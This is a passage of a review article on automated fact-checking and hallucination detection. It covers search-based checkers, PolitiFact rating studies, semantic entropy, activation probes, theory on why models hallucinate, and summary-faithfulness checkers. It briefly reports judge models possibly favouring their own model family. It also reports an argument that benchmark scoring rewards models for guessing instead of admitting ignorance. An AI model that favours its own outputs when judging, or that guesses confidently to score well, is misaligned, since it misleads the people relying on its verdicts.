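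The comparison favoured SAFE. The annotators had checked claims against Wikipedia, whereas SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements searched the whole web. A true fact missing from Wikipedia would count against the annotators even though they had followed their instructions. These researchers had also built SAFE. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that outperforming crowd workers is not the same as outperforming professional fact-checkers. The later version of the paper claimed only that such systems can outperform crowd annotators.

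*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also uses biographies, but shows how often two people agree with each other. Two of the researchers, with access to the web, checked claims from eight biographies in each of three languages. A small model wrote the biographies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had judged the same claims.

| Language | Claims | Two people agreed | Model and people agreed |
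| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 109 | 88.1% (kappa 0.73) | 75.7% (0.53) |
| German | 71 | 88.7% (0.76) | 85.9% (0.72) |
| Hindi | 71 | 100% (1.00) | 83.1% (0.63) |

In English, the model agreed with the two annotators clearly less often than they agreed with each other. In German, the gap was only two claims. The annotators spoke neither German nor Hindi and used machine translations for both, so the English results are the most reliable, though all the claims come from eight biographies. Srey and colleagues do not describe a search step for the model, so it may have judged from memory while the annotators could look things up. That would put it at a disadvantage much like that of SAFE's crowd annotators. Nobody settled the disagreements this time, so we cannot tell from the figures who was right.

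### Political claims and the fact-checker's own verdict

Political claims are harder to verify, and rating them on PolitiFact's six-step scale adds to the difficulty. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings. They collected almost all of PolitiFact's fact-checks from 2007 to October 2024 and reported the main results on 6,137 of them. Each model received the claim and the name of whoever made it, and chose one of the six ratings or "not enough information".

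Standard models without search had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. The test is strict, because choosing "mostly true" for a claim rated "true" counts as just as wrong as choosing "false". In an earlier study that the researchers cite, GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only options were true and false. Models trained to reason step by step before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than their standard versions, and one of Google's scored 0.03 lower.

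DeVerna and colleagues describe the benefit of web search as moderate, but it varied widely between models. Search raised macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and by 0.35 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Google's Gemini models did worse with search, and they hardly ever cited a page.

The researchers then built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, the system retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the prompt. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average. GPT-4o, the best standard model, reached 0.90 with the summaries. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* gives its score without them as 0.27. The researchers concluded that language models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

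The design does not support such a general conclusion. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, using the same labels the model had to choose from, and the right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims. To answer correctly, a model only had to recognise which summary matched the claim and copy the rating. This mostly tests whether a model can find and repeat a human judgement, which is useful when an old claim is repeated. It does little to show whether the model could have weighed the evidence in the article. Testing that would have required the researchers to remove the ratings from the summaries, along with any sentence that revealed the verdict.

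Web search also gave the models access to human verdicts. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and those articles probably account for much of its 0.50 gain. The study therefore doesn't test whether a model can find raw evidence and judge a claim that nobody has already judged. The two OpenAI models cited fact-checking sites most often. Nearly all the sources had high reliability ratings, and overall they leaned left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

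DeVerna and colleagues published the final version of their paper in July 2026, but the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0, date from early 2025 or before. Newer models may well do better, especially at searching. The 2026 studies on AVeriTeC include newer models, but mostly small or cheap ones, and they use four verdicts instead of six, so we can't infer from them how the strongest current models would do on PolitiFact's scale.

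### Claims that nobody has checked yet

Testing a checker on new claims is difficult because researchers need a human verdict to score it, and once they have one, somebody has already checked the claim. They get around this by limiting the checker to pages older than the claim, the same limit AVeriTeC's annotators worked under.

*ClaimCheck* first looks for an existing fact-check of the claim on 17 trusted sites, and collects its own evidence only if it finds none. Without this matching step, accuracy fell only from 62.6% to 59.8%, so the system did not depend heavily on earlier fact-checks. However, 59.8% is slightly below the 61% that always answering "refuted" would score.

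Date filters also let through pages published after the claim being checked. In *ClaimCheck*'s worked example, about a remark on Donald Trump and climate change, one of the pages is a US Environmental Protection Agency press release about its administrator, Lee Zeldin. Zeldin took office in 2025, and the claims in that test set all date from 2020 or earlier. If the example comes from a real run, the filter missed a page published more than four years after the claim.

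Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test on 199 claims, some with images. All came from fact-checks published after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model searched the open web for pages older than each claim. DEFAME with GPT-4o got 54.5% of the verdicts right, and SkillCheck with GPT-4o got 60.1%. A newer Qwen model reached 62.9% with SkillCheck, but it was trained later and may have seen some of the fact-checks. All three figures are well below the 74.8% that SkillCheck with GPT-4o scored on AVeriTeC. The two tests use different claims and differ in one of their four labels, so searching the open web does not explain the whole drop. AVeriTeC leaves out claims that depend on images, which now have their own competition, as Drchal (2026) notes in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*.

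Real new claims could be harder still, because these tests include only claims that fact-checkers chose and managed to resolve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) similarly criticises FEVER, AVeriTeC and other such tests for assuming that the evidence is clean and complete. In the first hours after a claim spreads, there may be few pages about it, and those may be wrong. DeVerna and colleagues did not test this. In one respect the tests are harder than real life, because a person checking a claim may also use evidence that appears after it was made.

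### Languages other than English

The largest multilingual comparison, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, covers 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected the claims from fact-checking organisations and converted the organisations' many rating systems into five labels. They tested five models from 2024 or earlier and found that accuracy varied considerably between languages and topics.

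GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73.31%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. The accuracy must refer only to the claims it answered, since a model that declines 43% cannot be right on more than 57% overall. GPT-4o was therefore right on about 42 of every 100 claims and wrong on about 15. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 62.73% and declined about 10%, so it was right on about 56 of every 100 and wrong on about 33. Llama would leave fewer claims for people to check, but it would give more wrong verdicts. GPT-4o is probably preferable for a newsroom that publishes verdicts, provided that somebody checks the claims it declines.

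All the models made more mistakes on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. GPT-3.5 had sorted the claims into these two groups, and Saju and colleagues agreed with it on 48 of the 50 claims they reviewed. It classed 60% of the claims as opinions, though professional fact-checkers had thought every claim worth checking. A checker that drops opinions before checking, as many claim-splitting methods do, could therefore discard much of what fact-checkers work on.

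### Scientific claims

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested three small open models on checking 2,035 claims from two datasets, one on scientific abstracts and one on clinical research. Each claim came with the right source text, from which the system picked the five most relevant sentences. In a trial on other claims from the first dataset, these five included at least one sentence that annotators had marked as evidence 94% of the time.

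Qwen3 8B performed best of the three, with a macro F1 of 0.79. The other two scored 0.72 and 0.64. Most of its errors came from answering "not enough evidence" too often, as it did for a third of the supported claims. When it answered "support", it was right 94% of the time. It found 80% of the contradicted claims, whereas the weakest model found 27%.

These scores look much better than those on AVeriTeC, but the task was easier in one important way, because it didn't involve finding the right paper. The way the researchers combined the datasets may also have raised the scores. Every contradicted claim came from one dataset and every claim without enough evidence came from the other, so a model could have used differences in style or subject, rather than the evidence, to help tell them apart.

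## Checking claims from the model's own knowledge

A language model can also judge a claim using only what it learned in training. Skipping the search can save several seconds per claim and prevents bad search results from misleading the model. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) calls this fact-checking without retrieval. Some methods need only the model's answers, so they work with any chatbot. Others need the probabilities the model gives to its words or the numbers it computes internally, which companies often keep private.

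### Asking for a verdict

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a claim is true. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) tested this in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*. They had GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, write about 90 news stories from prompts that each contained an error, such as the late basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. They split the stories into claims by hand, asked the models for verdicts, and looked up the right answers themselves. These are GPT-4o's results on the 697 claims from its own stories.

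| | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 165 true claims, from memory | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| 165 true claims, with search | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| 532 false claims, from memory | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| 532 false claims, with search | 72% | 13% | 16% |

From memory, GPT-4o gave no verdict on 45% of the claims, but 91% of the verdicts it gave were correct. With search results it gave verdicts far more often, but the share that were correct fell to 84%. It also did worse on true claims than it had from memory. For 114 claims the search returned nothing, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of those verdicts were correct. Yao and colleagues suspect that it treated the lack of results as evidence that the claim was false. Guessing "false" is usually right in a test where three quarters of the claims are false, but it would be wrong for true claims that few websites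 mention.

Without search, GPT-4o failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 80% of local news claims, compared with 39% of national and international ones. Newer models have learned more facts, but their training can't cover events that happen after it ends. GPT-4o also made more mistakes on its own claims than on GLM's (4.7% against 1.4%), mostly by accepting false ones. This may be an example of judge models favouring their own model family.

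The wording of a claim can also affect how well models check it. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models detect hallucinations less well in negated text and tend to call it hallucinated.

In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and then rewrites it. A 2024 analysis by Kamoi and colleagues, cited by Vazhentsev and colleagues, found that this typically does not work well without outside feedback. Models have since become much better at reasoning, which helps when the answer follows from the question itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, answering 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found the single D. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as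 a person's birthday.

### Asking how sure the model is

A model can also state how confident it is, for example as a percentage. Another method, P(True), is to ask the model whether an answer is true and measure the probability it gives to the reply "True". The probabilities of the words in the answer itself are also informative. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give "footballer" a high probability, but after "John Smith is a" it should spread the probability across many professions.

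Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn any of these numbers into a verdict. To compare methods without choosing one, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. An AUROC of 0.8 means the method ranks four out of five such pairs correctly, which is different from getting 80% of verdicts right.

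A model's confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training but less so after reinforcement learning. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets and found that the usefulness of stated confidence varies strongly between tasks and models.

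### Comparing several answers

When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation was itself a warning. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a checker on this idea. The model writes a text and then responds to the same prompt N more times. In the best-performing version, a judge model reads each sentence of the original text and decides whether each of the new samples supports it. The sentence's score is

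S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

where x is 0 for a sample that supports the sentence, 1 for one that does not, and 0.5 if the judge gives no clear answer. If 14 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.70 and is probably a hallucination.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3. People labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The researchers scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all cut-offs. Random guessing would score 0.73, the share of sentences with errors. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.93, and the best method based on GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 0.88. The correlation with human scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when the judge compared the sentences with the opening of the actual Wikipedia article. A later method, *FactSelfCheck* (2025),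 compares single facts instead of sentences.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The model answers a question several times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The entropy is then

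SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. If the word probabilities are unavailable, p(c) is simply the share of answers in the group.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. Suppose that ten samples contain six answers of G12C, three of G12D and one of EGFR, another protein (the counts are invented). Then

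SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. The method groups answers by meaning first because an entropy based on wording could also reach 2.30 if the model gave the right answer in ten different ways. A high score means the model is unsure, but it does not show which answer is right, although the most common answer is correct in this example.

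The grouping can go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The method put these answers in separate groups because the full date implies the year but not the reverse, so it flagged a correct answer.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models tested are now old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller today. Semantic entropy needs no human labels to run, though Farquhar and colleagues used reference answers to test it.

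Sampling measures how stable a model's own answers are, so to check someone else's claim, a system must first turn it into a question. Farquhar and colleagues did this with 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. They had a model write questions that each claim might answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and compared those answers with the claim.

### Errors that a model repeats

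If all ten answers about sotorasib were the incorrect G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0, the same as if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that learned a common misconception in training will repeat it every time, so semantic entropy would not detect the error.

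In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They sampled 15 answers to each trivia or science question and separated the errors a model repeated every time from those that varied. The table gives the AUROC range across four models and two datasets.

| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
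| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing on repeated errors. This makes sense because a repeated error shows no variation, while a model's answers sometimes vary on questions it gets right. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also found that entropy misses confident errors in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

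Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones, and sometimes slightly more. If this holds for current models, which are much stronger than the ones Tan and colleagues tested, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B did. Part of the gain probably comes from using a second model with more knowledge. When a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters helped to check one with 7 billion, the best weighting gave zero weight to the smaller model's activations.

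### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a text. Researchers record a model's activations on statements labelled true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The probe can then score new statements without the model generating any text. An early probe, from Azaria and Mitchell in 2023, was right 60% to 80% of the time, according to Vazhentsev and colleagues.

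Vazhentsev and colleagues' own method, INTRA, takes a weighted average of the activations over the words of the claim at each layer. A simple classifier turns each average into a probability that the claim is true. A regression then combines the probabilities from the middle third of the layers, which tend to be the most informative. The researchers compared INTRA with 17 other methods on nine datasets, including AVeriTeC. The main methods had the following AUROC scores.

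| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model for a score | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Asking for a score, with search results | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

INTRA was slightly better than asking the model, and it matched search on only one of the three models. However, it used about a twentieth of the computing time. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 0.840 from memory alone, so a larger model's knowledge was more useful here than search results given to a small model. The study did not test GPT-4.1 with search, or any frontier model from 2026.

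Probes also tend to learn features of their training data that do not carry over to other data. One probe did well on the simple statements it was designed for, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", but poorly on claims from longer texts. Li and colleagues similarly found that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee an improvement. Claims in other languages were harder still. Vazhentsev and colleagues had enough data to compare methods in five languages, and the best method for each language scored between 0.59 and 0.71.

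A probe classifies claims without human judgement, but it must be trained on labelled examples. Those labels can also be produced automatically. A larger Llama model labelled the claims in one of the nine datasets as true or false, so part of the test measured agreement with another model.

### Why models produce errors they cannot recognise

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucinations by linking two tasks: producing valid statements and telling valid statements from invalid ones. Take all plausible statements on a subject, and call the valid ones V and the errors E. Now make a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which the argument assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts as accepting a statement if it would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E|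 is the number of possible errors. The inequality is

err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_test is the share of test statements it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single cut-off. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

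If the model accepts an error in the test, it gives that error enough probability that it will sometimes produce it. If it rejects valid statements, it gives them too little probability, and a calibrated model must then put the missing probability on other statements it rejects. Most of these are errors, because there are many more errors than valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

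A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the birthday statements in such a test, at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or about 19%, of its birthday answers will be wrong. For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training text.

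The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, which is cautious because errors would probably lead to more hallucinations. The more important assumption is that the model is calibrated. Initial training pushes a model towards calibration, but a model that always says "I don't know" is badly calibrated and makes no errors, so the theorem doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in finished products. The result also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is whatever the training documents could contain, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia would be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 version allows any division into valid statements and errors.

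The inequality implies that a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will produce wrong ones, but not that a model could recognise its own errors if asked. If a fact is missing from a model's training, the model lacks the information it needs to state it or check it.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how tests are scored. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model with even a small chance of being right does better by guessing. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline.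 The incentive to guess follows from the scoring, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the new rule to see how much difference it would make. Checkers scored on accuracy have the same incentive, although how often a checker should abstain is a policy choice.

### When automatic detection is possible

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector could learn to spot hallucinations at all. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector is given the list but not told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether the language model can produce any given statement. After each true statement it receives, it guesses whether everything the model can produce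 is true. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

They prove that a detector can succeed in every case only if it could also work out which world is real from true statements alone. Research from 1980 had shown that this is impossible for most collections of worlds. For example, suppose a model states that a book has a page 1, a page 2 and so on without end. In one possible world the book is endless, and in the others it stops at some page. A detector that has seen a thousand true statements about pages cannot tell whether the book stops at page 1,000. If it waits a long time and then calls the model wrong, page 1,001 may still appear, and this can happen again and again. The paper's illustration, about the multiples of whole numbers, does not show this impossibility, because the smallest number that appears is enough to identify the right world.

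Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given statements labelled true and false can determine whether a model produces false statements, for every countable collection of worlds. The detector looks for a statement that is labelled false and that the model would produce. One such statement, such as "the book has a page 1,001", is enough to show that the model produces false statements. They conclude that labels from experts are essential.

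This goes further than the proof, which requires labels but does not require them to come from experts or even from people. The labels must also be free of mistakes, and the sequence eventually includes every possible statement with its label, so someone or something must already have checked them all. The theorem sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs. One false statement that the model would produce is enough to prove that it hallucinates, but the detector can never confirm that a model does not hallucinate, because a later label may still reveal an error.

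The theorem also doesn't cover the usual task of a checker. It leaves out prompts, and under its definition a model fails if any statement it can produce is false. It also requires eventual certainty in every possible world. Semantic entropy only has to be right more often than chance, so it can catch many errors without labels and still be consistent with the impossibility result.

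## Checking a summary against its source document

Checking whether a summary is faithful requires careful reading, which can be difficult. It requires no search, because the source document is the evidence, and it should require no outside knowledge.

*MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker, Lin, says that some airlines will blame factors beyond their control, such as the weather and labour problems. The other, Trippler, replies that those are within their control, but then adds "Weather, I understand" and tells the airlines to sort out their labour problems. A language model wrote in its summary that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The summary is right about labour but wrong about the weather.

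### Entailment between sentences

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers had trained models to recognise entailment between sentences almost as well as people do. When an early test used such a model to judge whether a whole document entailed its summary, accuracy was only 52%. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this in *SummaC* to the length of the input, because the models had learned from single sentences. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

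SummaC instead scores every document sentence against every summary sentence. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
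| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The method keeps the highest score in each column, which comes from the document sentence that best supports that part of the summary, and averages them:

score = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. The average can hide errors in longer summaries, since a ten-sentence summary with one such sentence would still score about 0.89.

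In the airline interview, no single sentence contains both the airlines' excuse and the reply to it, so every pair would probably get a low score and the checker would flag the summary. That would be correct, but because the checker never combines two sentences of the source, it would probably also flag a corrected summary that mentioned only labour.

Entailment models are still used because they are small and cheap to run. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used one to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. It compared each sentence with the whole trial record. A similar setup failed in Laban and colleagues' example, so the scores may be unreliable for long records.

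### Questions put to both texts

Another method, described in *TRUE* (2022), turns the summary into questions and looks for the answers in the source. One model picks a phrase in the summary and writes a question that the phrase answers. A second model answers the question from the source, or reports that the source contains no answer. The program then compares this answer with the original phrase and combines the results for all the questions into one score.

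*FEQA* (2020) includes an example of an error this method can catch. A news story reported that the world's oldest person, born on 5 March 1898, had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. A model's summary gave 5 March 1898 as the date of her death. That date appears in the source, so a check for matching words would miss the error. But if the question is "When did the world's oldest person die?", the summary's answer is 5 March 1898 and the source's is a few weeks after her 117th birthday. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that a question with mismatched answers also shows which words are wrong and why.

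The airline summary is harder. Both texts give the same answer, weather and labour problems, to the question "What do some airlines say is beyond their control?" Only a question such as "Who disagrees that the weather is beyond the airlines' control?" exposes the error. The summary's answer is "experts", but the source has no answer, and the second model has to report that instead of replying "Trippler". Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *QAFactEval* that writing the questions and deciding whether the source can answer them were especially important steps. Their improved question-answering method beat the best entailment method on SummaC's test data, and combining the two did better still.

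To find what a summary leaves out, some methods also use questions written from the document and test whether they can be answered from the summary. Questions written from the summary alone cannot reveal these omissions.

### Small trained checkers

*MiniCheck* trained a model with 770 million parameters, small by current standards, to check summaries against their source documents. People had labelled too few real errors to train on, so GPT-4 generated examples in two ways.

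In the first, the researchers had a model split human-written claims into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document containing all these sentences. It then wrote another version with one sentence missing, which usually no longer supported the claim. In the second, GPT-4 summarised passages from real documents. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from a passage and used a model to check which facts the passage no longer supported. A checker trained on such examples has to combine sentences and check every fact, as the airline summary requires.

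The training data consisted of 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The test used ten datasets with human labels.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of 13,000 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QAFactEval (questions) | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC (sentence pairs) | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck came close to GPT-4's performance at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Its synthetic examples needed no human verdicts, but the researchers still needed human labels to show that it worked. The second version of SummaC illustrates the risk of testing on too little data. It replaces the highest scores with a small layer trained on artificial errors, and it reached 74.4% on Laban and colleagues' own collection of datasets but only 62.1% here, below the simple average.

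HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) is even smaller. Its open version has 110 million parameters, and users have downloaded the HHEM models more than 3.5 million times. Vectara developed it and uses it to rank language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), many of them from Vectara, describe its performance in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The company keeps most details of the training confidential, but the data included RAGTruth, a collection of real model responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. MiniCheck, by contrast, learned from synthetic examples and an existing entailment dataset.

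### Judging claim by claim or all at once

A judge model can check a summary against its source as a whole or one claim at a time. The airline sentence splits into four claims, two about what airlines argue and two about what experts think. Only the claim that experts disagree about the weather fails, so checking each claim separately locates the error. A judge that reads the whole sentence at once has to detect the difference between weather and labour without that breakdown.

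In *MiniCheck*'s tests, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points but doubled its cost. Tamber and colleagues compared both approaches on four datasets of summaries. The table shows average balanced accuracy. For the general models, the right-hand column uses the better of two prompts.

| Checker | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 67.1% | 65.8% |
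| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 76.2% |

Splitting summaries into separate claims helped most of the small models and hurt the large ones. Small models probably handle long summaries poorly, so shorter claims make the task easier. Large models can process the whole text, and splitting gives them more chances to reject a correct claim, which causes the entire summary to be rejected. The prompts also differed between the two columns, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

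Claim-by-claim judging is still common where the location of an error matters. In a 2026 competition for summarising doctor-patient conversations, the organisers used Google's Gemma 4 31B to check each atomic claim in the notes. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, a 2026 paper by one of the teams, reports that the judge's faithfulness scores for 21 entries correlated strongly (0.91) with a separate score based on matching medical terms. The term-matching score compared the notes with references written by a language model, so the correlation is between two automated measures and doesn't show that either matches a doctor's verdict.

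How well judge models match people varies with the material. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' verdicts. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short hotel descriptions and found that judge models flagged far too much or far too little. A simple count of shared words correlated fairly well with human ratings (r = 0.63) and often did better than more complex methods. These descriptions probably stay close to the wording of the hotel data, which would favour word counts. A word count would miss the wrong date of death in the *FEQA* example.

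### Summaries on which checkers disagree

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from difficult cases, because researchers learn little about a good checker from obvious errors. They ran five checkers, including HHEM and GPT-4o, on summaries by ten language models and kept passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination, then marked the errors.

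Many errors are small. One source lists the weights of goldfish and koi, and the summary gives koi the goldfish's weight. Another source says the actor Sheryl Lee completed the 2017 revival of *Twin Peaks* in 2016, but the summary says she returned to the role in 2017. The annotators counted this as an error, though a reader could take "in 2017" to refer to the series.

The annotators labelled a summary consistent if it had no hallucination, unwanted if it had a clear and unwelcome one, benign if it added something supported by general knowledge but not by the source, and questionable if people might disagree about it. When Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as errors, the best checker, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

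This result is weak evidence about how checkers perform on ordinary summaries. If five checkers split three to two on a summary, two or three of them must be right, so selecting such summaries pushes the accuracy of those five towards 50%. HHEM shows how much this can matter. In Tamber and colleagues' later test on FaithBench, it scored 53% when it checked each summary as a whole, as it had during the selection, but 67% when it checked each claim separately.

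For that later test, Tamber and colleagues kept only the unwanted and consistent summaries, which are the clearest cases. Without examples, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. They then tried FaithJudge, a method that first shows the model the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked and the labels they gave. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0%. It caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. With examples, GPT-4o reached 79.5% and Llama 3.3 70B reached 77.5%, both higher than o3-mini without examples. When benign and questionable summaries also counted as errors, the examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.2% to 77.6%.

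The improvement came from human labels on other summaries of the same article. Different models often make mistakes on the same part of an article, so an annotator's note on one summary may describe the very error that the judge has to find in the next. This resembles DeVerna and colleagues' test, in which models did well once they were given PolitiFact's verdicts. The examples may also have taught the judge how strict these annotators were. Showing the judge annotated summaries of other articles could separate the two effects. If it did just as well, the benefit would come from learning the annotators' standard, and a single set of labels could be used for any document.

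As it stands, FaithJudge suits a ranking of language models, where every new model summarises the same articles and people need to annotate summaries of each article only once. It doesn't help someone with a new document, because annotating nine summaries of it would take longer than checking one. The examples also helped less on easier material, raising o3-mini's score on RAGTruth's summaries from 80.3% to 84.9%.

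### A judge tested on 320 responses

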